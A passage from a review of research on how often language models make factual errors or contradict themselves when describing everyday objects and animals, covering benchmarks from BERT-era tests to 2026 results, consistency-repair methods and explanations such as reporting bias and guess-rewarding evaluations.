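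The other reason is that the prompts set the subject of each claim. GPT-3 wrote that "board games can be attached to the wall", and one of GPT-2's statements also begins with "Board games can be attached to", so the opening probably came from the prompt. Few sensible endings fit that opening, and a model describing board games freely would be unlikely to use it.

GPT-3's rates are history too. Bhagavatula and colleagues themselves warned in 2022 that newer versions might do better.

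### GPT-4 on woodpeckers, Spitfires and a Rolls-Royce

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a small check from January 2024, in *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions*. Saha, Van Horn and Maji (2024) wanted written descriptions for training an image classifier, so they asked GPT-4 for an exhaustive list of the characteristics that distinguish, for example, a downy woodpecker from other birds in a photograph. GPT-4 wrote these lists from memory, at temperature zero.

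The researchers then took four to six classes from each of three sets (birds, aircraft and cars), with about 20 sentences per class. Participants checked each sentence against sources such as Wikipedia and the website All About Birds, and marked it correct, incorrect or unsure. They were unsure about 2–4% of the sentences. Of the rest, they marked 96% correct for both birds and cars, and 90% for aircraft.

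The aircraft errors were mainly in measurements. For example, GPT-4 gave one aircraft a range of about 3,600 kilometres, while Wikipedia gave 3,100 and later changed it to 2,770. GPT-4's figure is false when checked against an encyclopedia, but few adults could tell from common knowledge whether it was right.

Saha and colleagues printed the marks for one class from each set:

| | Sentences | Marked incorrect |
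|---|---|---|
| Downy woodpecker | 25 | A black head and neck |
| Spitfire | 20 | A short wingspan compared with its length |
| Rolls-Royce Ghost (2012) | 20 | Round LED headlights; a large, round fuel cap |

These are better examples of hallucinated attributes, since anyone with a good photograph could see that they are wrong. The participants' marks are not always reliable. They were unsure whether the woodpecker's stiff tail supports it against tree trunks, which it does, and they accepted that a Spitfire has a large, bubble-shaped canopy, although only later models had one.

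Each set also has only 80 to 120 sentences (four to six classes with 20 sentences each), so an error rate of 4% means three to five wrong sentences. With four errors in 100 sentences, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to 9.8%, and it would be wider if the errors clustered in one class. The gap between birds and aircraft could easily be due to chance.

At an error rate of 4% per sentence, 56% of 20-sentence lists would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Under Liu and colleagues' all-or-nothing definition, most of GPT-4's lists would then count as hallucinations, although nearly all of their sentences were true.

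The check was harder than one on everyday things, because most adults can describe a woodpecker but not a downy woodpecker. GPT-4 often failed to recognize plants and animals from a much larger dataset until the researchers added their scientific names. However, asking for an exhaustive list may also lead a model to list false attributes. Given the same request for the common tern, the smaller Llama 2 7B listed crescent-shaped yellow patches on the forehead, upper wing and lower wing. Nobody scored that list, but a common tern has none of these patches. GPT-4's list correctly included the black cap, forked tail and red legs.

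Even this result is now old, since the researchers used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

### General questions in 2025

Two sets of results from 2025 bear only indirectly on descriptions of everyday objects and animals. In the first, Nguyen and colleagues scored agreement with majority opinion, and on factual statements GPT-4o scored 76.2% and the median person 78.5%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because each person rated only 50 statements and the model rated all of them. Neither score is an error rate, because a model can lose points by misjudging what other people think.

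OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) is more useful. Its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives rates for long answers written without web access. gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, had rates of 1.1% on LongFact's questions about concepts, 1.4% on its questions about objects, and 3.7% on FActScore's biographies. LongFact's "objects" are specific named things within general topics, not kinds of thing such as typewriters.

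The error rate depends a good deal on the questions. Another chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers questions that people actually asked ChatGPT. On these, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect even with web search, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. That is about four times gpt-5-thinking's error rate on LongFact. Requests to describe a familiar animal are probably among the easier ones, so the LongFact rate seems the better guide, but gpt-5-thinking is more than a year old.

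### Elementary questions in November 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people can answer easily. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the names, clause order or layout but require the same skill. Seventy-nine families include images, and the other 57 are text only.

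Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept only families where at least three people succeeded. The models also worked without tools and answered every prompt six times. A judge model compared each final answer with a reference answer.

The usual score, pass@1, is the share of single answers that are correct. If a model gets $c$ of its six answers to a prompt right, pass@1 for that prompt is $c/6$. The stricter score, family pass^4, is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six will all be correct for all four prompts in a family. This takes 16 correct answers in a row. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to prompt $j$, then

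$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Suppose a model answers three of the prompts correctly all six times and the fourth prompt five times out of six. It has made one mistake in 24 answers, so its pass@1 is 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and only five exclude the mistake, so the family score is one third. If the model makes three or more mistakes on any prompt, the family score is zero.

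Most current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write. The table gives results for some of the models at their highest tested effort, with family pass^4 at low effort for comparison.

| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
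| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 8.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. With a pass@1 of 97.8%, it would have scored only about 70% if its errors had fallen at random. It scored higher because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it got wrong almost every time. On about 2% of the prompts, it would probably give no right answer even in four attempts. Weaker models were less predictable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, had a pass@1 of 69% but an 84% chance of at least one right answer in four attempts.

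Asking a model for a description again can expose an occasional slip, because the answers will differ, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Rephrasing may help more. Across the 12 best models, most families with any failure had only one prompt that caused errors, and the models answered the other three correctly all six times. But the prompts in a family are different questions, so this is weaker evidence than rewording the same question would give.

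Most of the errors came from misreading images. The top nine models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misreading a direction. A second judge model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to it. These errors have little to do with descriptions written from memory. Another 8% of the wrong answers are more relevant because the model accepted a false premise or gave the stock answer to a well-known puzzle whose details had changed.

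More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon's effort was raised from low to high, its family score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. On the exam's commonsense and physical reasoning questions, the average gain across the 18 models was 13.8 percentage points, based on only four families. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall from extra effort. A test of descriptions should at least report the effort setting, since the same model can do much worse with less reasoning.

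### Why the exam's scores are not error rates for descriptions

Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because models failed them. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a variant qualified only if at least one model in a slightly larger group got it wrong. Reviewers also had to find a failure shocking. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't chosen because those models failed them. The questions are still much more likely to cause errors than a random sample of easy questions would be.

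The exam also doesn't score free descriptions. Each prompt has a short answer to compare with a reference, while a description makes a dozen claims that the model chooses. At least 30 of the 57 text-only families test following formatting rules, manipulating symbols, doing arithmetic or editing strings of letters. Results on those families don't show whether a model would wrongly describe a penguin as having fur.

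A score below 100% also doesn't show that people would do better. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, below the leading models' pass@1 on the whole exam. Nobody asked them to repeat the questions or try the variants. A person with a 90.8% chance of success on each of 16 independent attempts would get all of them right only about 21% of the time.

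### What rate to expect for an egg or a penguin

The measurements differ in task and standard as well as in model, so they can't be joined into a single trend.

| Year | Model | Task | Standard of truth | Wrong or rejected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BERT-Large | Fill in a number | Vetted sentences | 62% | History |
| 2021 | GPT-3 | Write statements about events | Three raters | 19% | History |
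| 2022 | GPT-3, three versions | Finish a generic | Three raters | 18–47% | History |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | List features of a class | Web sources | 4–10% | History |
| 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Long answers on general topics | Fact check of claims | 1.1–1.4% | Ageing |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Elementary questions | Reference answers | 2.2% | Current |

The strongest current models probably get fewer than one in a hundred claims wrong when they describe familiar things, because they are newer than gpt-5-thinking and subjects like penguins are easier than most general topics. Small models and models that do little reasoning probably do worse. These are guesses extrapolated from other tasks, and a proper test could prove them wrong.

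Even a 1% error rate per claim would be noticeable. If errors were independent, about 11% of descriptions with 12 claims would contain at least one false attribute. At a 0.2% error rate, about 2% would, which is still many wrong descriptions for anyone generating tens of thousands.

Low rates are also hard to measure, which may be partly why nobody has published one. If 1% of claims were actually wrong, a checker that misjudged 5% of claims would mark 5.9% as wrong, so people would have to review every claim it rejected.

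Comparing prompts is even harder. At an error rate of 0.5%, 100 descriptions with 12 claims each contain about six false attributes. A prompt that halved the rate would leave three, and that difference could easily be due to chance. An experimenter needs to collect thousands of descriptions, use a weaker model, or choose less familiar things to describe. With either of the last two options, it is less certain that the result applies to a strong model describing everyday things.

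## Do models contradict themselves about the same object?

Older language models often contradicted themselves about the same object. GPT-3 answered "true" when asked whether an egg's shell surrounds the yolk and also when asked whether the yolk surrounds the shell. A program can detect this kind of contradiction without an answer key, because the two answers can't both be right. The main measurements date from 2021 to 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the most relevant one on a model from 2025 or 2026.

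### A hundred everyday things

The egg belongs to ParRoT (Parts and Relations of Things), a test set from *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022). It covers 100 things that a child would know, such as a tree, a dog, a flashlight and a typewriter. Gu and colleagues found a diagram of each thing and listed its parts. Three online workers per thing then drew a graph of how the parts relate, using 14 relations. Eleven are spatial, such as "above" and "surrounds". The others cover direct connection and dependence, such as a flashlight's bulb requiring the batteries.

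The 300 drawings contained 2,752 relations, and the researchers added whatever followed from them. For example, if a tree's trunk is above its roots, the roots are below the trunk and not above it, and the trunk is not below the roots. This brought the total to 11,720 statements, of which 6,894 were true and 4,826 false. The workers contradicted one another on only 80 of them. For the guitar, one worker made the neck part of the fingerboard and another made the fingerboard part of the neck.

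Gu and colleagues tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and Macaw, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. Each model judged one statement at a time as true or false. The researchers asked about every relation between every pair of parts, far more than 11,720 questions. They measured consistency on all the answers, but accuracy only on the statements in the answer key.

### Four constraints

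The consistency check uses four rules, or constraints, that follow from the meaning of the relations.

| Constraint | Example | Violations by GPT-3 | Violations by Macaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | If the lid is next to the handle, the handle is next to the lid | 1,987 of 2,994 (66%) | 3,089 of 10,305 (30%) |
| Asymmetric | If the shell surrounds the yolk, the yolk does not surround the shell | 4,699 of 20,422 (23%) | 42,170 of 64,910 (65%) |
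| Inverse | The trunk is above the roots exactly when the roots are below the trunk | 13,869 of 19,495 (71%) | 21,642 of 64,361 (34%) |
| Transitive | If the shell surrounds the white and the white surrounds the yolk, the shell surrounds the yolk | 6,550 of 20,354 (32%) | 44,121 of 437,746 (10%) |
| All four | | 27,105 of 63,265 (42.8%) | 111,022 of 577,322 (19.2%) |

The percentages are rates of conditional violation, written $\tau$:

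$$\tau = \frac{\text{constraints violated}}{\text{constraints that applied}} = \frac{27{,}105}{63{,}265} \approx 0.428 \text{ for GPT-3}$$

A constraint applies only if the model has accepted a statement that triggers it. For example, the inverse constraint applies only if the model has accepted at least one of "the trunk is above the roots" and "the roots are below the trunk". Without this condition, a model could score well by answering "false" to nearly everything.

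Under this condition, some wrong answers also don't count as contradictions. For example, GPT-3 rejected both "trunk is above the roots" and "trunk is below the roots". The first rejection is an error, but the two rejections are consistent with each other, since one part of an object can be neither above nor below another.

The totals are a poor way to compare the two models because three quarters of the constraints that applied to Macaw were transitive, and it rarely violated those. If the four kinds of constraint count equally, the average violation rate is 48% for GPT-3 and 35% for Macaw, a much smaller gap than in the totals.

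GPT-3 also accepted far fewer statements as true than Macaw did, about 13% compared with about 58%. A model that accepts few statements will often accept only one half of an inverse pair, while one that accepts most statements will often accept both halves of an asymmetric pair. A model that answered at random but said "true" as often as GPT-3 did would violate about 93% of the inverse constraints that applied and 7% of the asymmetric ones. At Macaw's rate, it would violate 59% and 41%.

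Both real models did better than this on inverse constraints and worse on asymmetric ones. A model that accepted "the shell surrounds the yolk" was more likely than usual to accept the reverse, as if the words mattered more than their order. Some of the excess may have occurred because the models accepted certain relations more readily than others.

### Repairing the answers

Gu and colleagues then used the contradictions to correct the answers. They gave a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) solver the four constraints and the model's confidence in each statement, measured as the probability it gave to "true" as against "false". The solver can change any answer, and it picks the set of truth values that preserves the most confidence while satisfying every constraint.

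The following example has made-up confidences.

| Statement | Model's answer | Confidence | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shell surrounds the yolk | True | 0.9 | True |
| The yolk is surrounded by the shell | True | 0.8 | True |
| The yolk surrounds the shell | True | 0.6 | False |
| The shell is surrounded by the yolk | False | 0.7 | False |

The inverse constraint requires the first two statements to have the same truth value, and likewise the last two. The asymmetric constraint forbids both pairs from being true at once. That leaves three possibilities. If the shell surrounds the yolk, the solver keeps three of the model's answers, with a total confidence of 2.4. If the yolk surrounds the shell, it keeps only the third answer, with a confidence of 0.6. If neither surrounds the other, it keeps only the fourth, with a confidence of 0.7. The solver therefore puts the shell on the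 outside and changes only the third answer.

A real egg also has a white, a membrane and an air cell. Including them gives 20 ordered pairs of parts and 280 statements, and changing one answer can force changes in many others.

The repair removes every violation by design. It also made the answers more accurate:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.8% | 70.3% |
| Macaw | 59.5% | 79.3% |
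| Always answering "true" | 58.8% | |

GPT-3 started below the score for always answering "true", and Macaw started barely above it. The gains are still impressive, because the solver uses only the model's own answers and some rules about words like "above", with no facts about eggs or trees. Those answers must already have contained much of the correct information.

The 11,720 statements are no more independent than claims from the same description. Each relation in a drawing usually produced about four statements. These statements obey the same constraints as the repaired answers, so the solver's repairs can add or remove several correct answers at once. The number of independent facts is closer to 2,752, the number of relations the workers drew.

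### A consistent picture can be false

After the repair, GPT-3's answers contained no contradictions of these four kinds, but about 30% of them were still wrong. The constraints check only whether the answers are consistent with each other. Swapping "surrounds" and "surrounded by" in every correct answer about an egg would put the shell inside the white and the white inside the yolk, yet the answers would still pass all four checks. The repair helps only when the model is, on the whole, more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

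It is also unclear how much these results apply to free descriptions, which may never mention whether the yolk surrounds the shell. The models had to guess which design of an object a question referred to, whereas the workers had a diagram. Still, similar confusion sometimes appeared in ordinary text. Gu and colleagues reproduce an answer from December 2022 in which ChatGPT wrote that the eggshell holds the white and the yolk together while the egg is frying.

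### BeliefBank

The idea of repairing a model's answers with a solver came from *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project on which Clark also worked. The researchers asked a smaller version of Macaw to judge 12,525 true-or-false statements about 85 animals and plants. Their 2,612 constraints concerned categories and attributes instead of the layout of parts, for example that if something is a dog, it has a tail, and that nothing is both a bird and a fish.

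Nearly all of the model's errors came from accepting false statements, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

BeliefBank's solver can break a constraint at a penalty, whereas ParRoT's must satisfy every constraint. Allowing exceptions makes sense for generics such as "dogs have tails", since a dog can lose its tail. In one example, the model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". Over the whole set, F1 rose from 69.3 to 85.8, and the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%.

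The same flexibility can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one case, the model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and the solver treated each of these answers as weak evidence that a rat is a cat. Together they outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed it to say that a rat is a cat.

Kassner and colleagues also tried a method that needs no solver when the model answers. They began each new question with some of the model's earlier answers about the same thing. The model answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the question began with its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Adding earlier answers chosen for relevance raised F1 to 79.5 without repair and to 86.6 with it. Answers about unrelated things made no significant difference. But a false earlier answer could cause another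 error. When the question began with the model's mistaken answer that a poodle is not a mammal, the model no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

Later researchers have tried to build such constraints into the model itself. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LoCo-LMs, a 2025 method that trains a model to give higher probability to sets of answers that obey given logical rules.

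### The same things in three tasks

Answers can also fit together poorly without directly contradicting each other. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and models organize 30 familiar concepts. Half were tools, such as a hammer and an anvil, and half were reptiles and amphibians, such as a tortoise and a toad.

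The researchers used three tasks. In one, the participant listed features and then judged which features applied to which concepts. In another, the participant saw three words and chose which of two was closer in meaning to the third. In the last, the participant rated the similarity of two things from 1 to 7. They turned the results of each task into a map that places similar things close together, then calculated how much one map could account for the variation in distances on another.

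| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and three-word choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Three-word choices and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

GPT-3's highest agreement only matched the lowest agreement among people. The human answers agreed at least this well even though the features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers came from American online workers. Asking models to reason step by step made the maps agree better for only some of the models tested.

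Part of the gap could be noise, since each human map combines several people's answers, which averages out individual slips. The result still suggests that a model's answers in one format are weak evidence of how it will answer in another. It doesn't show that GPT-3 made false statements, since a model could give a hammer and a saw a strange similarity rating and still describe each perfectly. But the feature lists did contain plain errors, such as listing wings as a feature of an anvil.

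### Does a model accept its own answers?

The most common way to compare two formats is to have a model answer a question and then ask it whether the answer is correct. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, call agreement between the two responses "generator-validator consistency". In their opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

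A model that approves of everything would be perfectly consistent by this simple definition. Li and colleagues kept such a model from scoring well by making it choose between answers. For factual questions, they asked the model to write one correct and one misleading answer, then asked it in a separate query which was correct. The two answers appeared in random order, so a model that guessed would be consistent half the time.

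GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases on average, but that average includes tasks such as arithmetic and playing a persona. On factual questions it was consistent in 95.3% of cases, compared with 89.6% for GPT-3.5 and 79.9% for Alpaca-30B, an open model. The factual questions were trivia, such as Bruce Willis's real first name, and questions about common animals such as penguins should be easier.

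Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-30B on its own answers, keeping only the consistent ones. After three rounds, its consistency on factual questions had risen from 79.9% to 96.4%, but its accuracy had improved much less. The share of its answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 66.3% to 67.5%, and its accuracy in judging answers rose from 65.4% to 69.6%. Exact matching is strict, so some of the answers that didn't match may have been right in substance. Accuracy improved considerably on some of the other tasks.

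Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, later applied a similar test to the parts of ordinary objects. They asked GPT-4 to list the parts of 847 things, and it listed 11,627. They checked about 4,000 of these by hand and found 97.5% correct, close to the 96% that Saha and colleagues found for GPT-4's sentences about birds and cars. They then asked GPT-4 about each part in both directions, for example whether the wheel is a part of the car and whether the car is a part of the wheel, and passed a pair only if both answers were right.

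GPT-4 passed the two-way test for 81% of the parts it had listed when the test used questions, and for 75% when it used true-or-false statements. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, listed parts with 92.9% accuracy but failed the test for most of them. Both models were far better at listing parts than at answering questions about them.

ParRoT's violation rates can't be read as error rates for descriptions, mainly because a model can accept that a car is part of a wheel and still list the parts of a car almost perfectly. Using yes-or-no questions to have a model check its own description is also risky, since the answers may be less reliable than the description.

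### Aligning the answer with the verdict

Current models can have better judgement than their answers suggest. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (July 2026), Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues trained models to give higher probability to answers that the same models judge to be correct.

Simply matching the two would be a mistake, because an answer can be improbable without being wrong. Asked for a piece of furniture, few people or models say "footstool". Rodriguez and colleagues therefore compare how probable an answer is when the prompt asks for a correct one ($p_G$) and when it asks for an incorrect one ($p_{G'}$). If $p_V$ is the probability that the model judges the answer correct, they show that for an ideally consistent speaker

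$$\frac{p_V}{1 - p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot r$$

Here $r$ measures whether the speaker favours the word more when giving wrong answers than right ones. Nobody can observe $r$ directly, so the researchers assume it is close to 1.

As an invented example, suppose a model asked for furniture outputs "footstool" with probability 0.001 and "car" with probability 0.002, so "car" ranks higher. Asked for something that is not furniture, the model outputs "footstool" with probability 0.0001 and "car" with probability 0.05. Dividing each word's first probability by its second gives 10 for "footstool" and 0.04 for "car", so a consistent model should accept a footstool as furniture with a probability of about 91% and a car with about 4%.

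One test used everyday categories, with prompts of the form "An example of a X is a", and measured how often a correct example scored higher than an incorrect one (chance is 50%). For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the figure was 67% using raw probabilities. The correction alone raised this to 81%, and training raised it to about 92%. The model's yes-or-no verdicts were already at 95%. Qwen 3.5 9B, a more recent small model, rose from 74% with the correction alone to 88% after training. An earlier training method without the correction did almost as well for Gemma and equally well for Qwen.

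These results don't yet show that a model trained this way would write better descriptions. The researchers scored fixed lists of candidate answers, including improbable ones, and note that they have not shown an effect on the single answer a model would give.

### Newer models

Although Gu and colleagues published their questions, no ParRoT results for models from 2025 or 2026 seem to exist. The closest substitute is *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which tests the same kind of logic on other subjects. The researchers asked 12 models which of two things came first, or which of two American places lay further east or north. "Before" is asymmetric and transitive, like "above", so the answers should fit into a single order. The researchers found an order that fitted a model's answers well, then counted the answers that contradicted that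 order, as a percentage of the number of pairs.

DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025, scored between 1.1% and 9.5% on three sets of 20 dated items, or 2 to 18 inconsistent answers among the 190 pairs in each set. It scored at most 1.1% on American cities and states. OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, scored between 3.7% and 14.7% on the dates and below 2% on the places. GPT-4o did better than o4-mini on the dates, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the differences. The small models and one large model, Qwen3-235B, scored between about 18% and 90%.

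The pattern suggests that strong models contradict themselves less about things they know well. Many people know that California is west of Texas, but few know when a particular ancient figure lived. If that interpretation is right, the best models of late 2026 should very rarely contradict themselves about eggs and penguins, though small models may still do so often.

Two other recent papers don't settle whether models contradict themselves about everyday objects. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fit the concept. Every model tested sometimes disagreed with itself, with incoherence scores from 0.02 to 0.64, but the concepts included technical ones such as slant rhyme.

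*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the game of twenty questions, in which a model secretly picks a thing and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The paper distinguishes open contradictions from switches to a different thing that still fits every earlier answer. For example, a model might start with a penguin in mind, answer that it is a bird, swims and eats fish, and finally reveal a puffin. A consistency check on the answers can't catch this switch because every answer is true of both birds. A description can likewise drift from a manual typewriter to an electric one without any two sentences contradicting each other.

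## Why do models make mistakes about things everyone knows?

Language models sometimes make mistakes about cats or chairs, even though their training text contains a vast amount about both. The best-known recent theory of hallucination deals mainly with rare facts, so it explains few of these errors. Other possible causes are that writers leave out what is obvious, that models can extend a category's attributes to members that lack them, and that a model can fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. Most of the evidence comes from short questions rather than free descriptions.

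### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the collection were true. To avoid errors, a model has to favour true statements over plausible false ones, and for some facts no pattern separates the two. Their main example is birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

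Kalai and colleagues turn the argument into a lower bound on the error rate. They use the model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, then relate the model's errors in writing to its errors in sorting:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly when half are valid and half are errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 erroneous ones. $|V|/|E|$ is then about 0.005, so if $\delta$ is also small, err must be at least nearly twice $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

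A simpler rule can be derived for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. The error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how likely the next item is to be new from the share of items seen only once.

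Developers then refine the model in post-training, often partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist after this stage because of the tests developers use to judge progress. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only raise the score. They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $t$ is 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, which has an expected score of 0.8 under ordinary marking, would then have an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know".

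Little of this applies to cats and chairs. Kalai and colleagues write that models seldom err on facts that texts mention often, such as Einstein's birthday. Unlike birthdays, the attributes of familiar things also follow patterns. Almost all birds have feathers, for example. Their general bound is weak here because there are few plausible wrong answers. Suppose the plausible answers to what covers a penguin's body are "feathers", "I don't know", "fur", "scales" and "bare skin". The first two are valid and the other three are wrong, so the fraction is 2/3, and the bound allows an error rate of zero even for a model that misclassified a third of the statements.

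The theory fits better when a description goes into unfamiliar detail. Saha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the wrong range for an aircraft, and that range is a number that follows no pattern and that few texts mention. The incentive to guess may also help explain why models sometimes invent items when asked for an exhaustive list. If rarity is the cause, wrong answers should tend to vary between attempts, as the three birthdays did, and become less common as the training text mentions the fact more often.

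Kalai and colleagues list other causes, including questions unlike those in the training text (some questions with false premises may be examples) and false statements in the text itself. Myths about animals are examples of such statements. A model that describes ostriches as burying their heads in the sand may be repeating what people write. If most adults believe the myth, checking the description against common knowledge will miss the error.

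### What writers leave out

People rarely state what their readers already know, so texts over-represent the unusual. A collection of text can therefore mention bananas often and still contain little about their usual colour. In Google Books, for example, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Gordon and Van Durme studied this effect, called reporting bias, in 2013 by counting word sequences in text.

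The banana figures come from *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether models inherit the bias. Online workers rated how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. The researchers sorted the objects into those with one typical colour, those with several, and those that can be any colour. They then gave prompts such as "Most bananas are" to GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all small models by present standards. They compared each model's colour probabilities with the workers' ratings and with counts of phrases such as "yellow banana" in Google Books.

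| Typical colours | Objects | Mentions with a colour | Agreement with people | Agreement with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (carrot) | 198 | 5.6% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Several (apple) | 208 | 9.7% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any (car) | 115 | 20.3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The last two columns show averages of two rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models matched the text much more closely than they matched people. Writers mentioned colour least for objects with one typical colour, and the models did worst on those objects, as reporting bias predicts.

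The evidence for that last point is weaker than it looks, because the gap between 0.40 and 0.43 could be due to chance. Scores vary so much between objects that the margin of error on the difference is about 0.05. A measure that compares whole distributions of colours shows a larger gap, but it favours objects such as cars and shirts, for which a model will be nearly right if it spreads its probability evenly over the colours.

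Training on images helped. Paik and colleagues trained a small network to extract colours from each model's internal representations, using up to 311 of the objects, and tested it on the rest. Agreement with people reached 0.64 for CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and 0.55 for the best text-only model. One would expect this gap if the training text lacked information about the objects' colours.

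Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", either alone or after five solved examples. The table gives the results for objects with one typical colour.

| Model | Examples in prompt | Correct colour | Agreement with people | Agreement with text counts |
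|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | None | 71% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3, largest version | Five | 82% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | None | 53% | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Five | 81% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

RoBERTa was right 43% of the time, while choosing the colour that appears most often with the object in Google Books would be right 44% of the time. Size therefore made a large difference. But without examples, both large models' answers still matched the text more closely than they matched people's answers. The examples contained no information about the object being asked about, so the models must already have encoded many typical colours that they didn't give without examples.

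GPT-3's answers also changed when the prompt included "most" or "some". Across all 521 objects, with no examples in the prompt, it chose the most typical colour 55.5% of the time with "most", 46.3% with neither word and 27.3% with "some". If it merely repeated the colour that appears most often beside a noun, "some" would not have lowered the figure so much.

Many of the remaining errors were debatable. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's mistakes on objects with one typical colour and found only one that was clearly wrong, which was calling a picnic basket red. The others included calling mangoes yellow (the official answer was orange) and kangaroos grey (the official answer was brown). If the same proportion held for all of PaLM's errors on these objects, its rate of clear errors was about 2%, although ten is a tiny sample.

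GPT-3 and PaLM are old, and many current models also train on images, which should weaken reporting bias further. Where the bias remains, the typical error should be to give a real but unusual attribute instead of the usual one, such as describing a banana as green. Reporting bias can also make a description omit obvious attributes, which lowers coverage but not precision. It does not explain well why a model would say a penguin has fur, unless texts often describe penguins as furry.

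### Birds fly, so penguins fly

A model can also make mistakes by applying a true generic to an exception, a danger that Allaway and colleagues saw in databases of generics. Inferring a member's attributes from its category, which psychologists call property inheritance, usually works. For example, few texts mention that corgis have kidneys, but anyone who knows that dogs have them can infer it.

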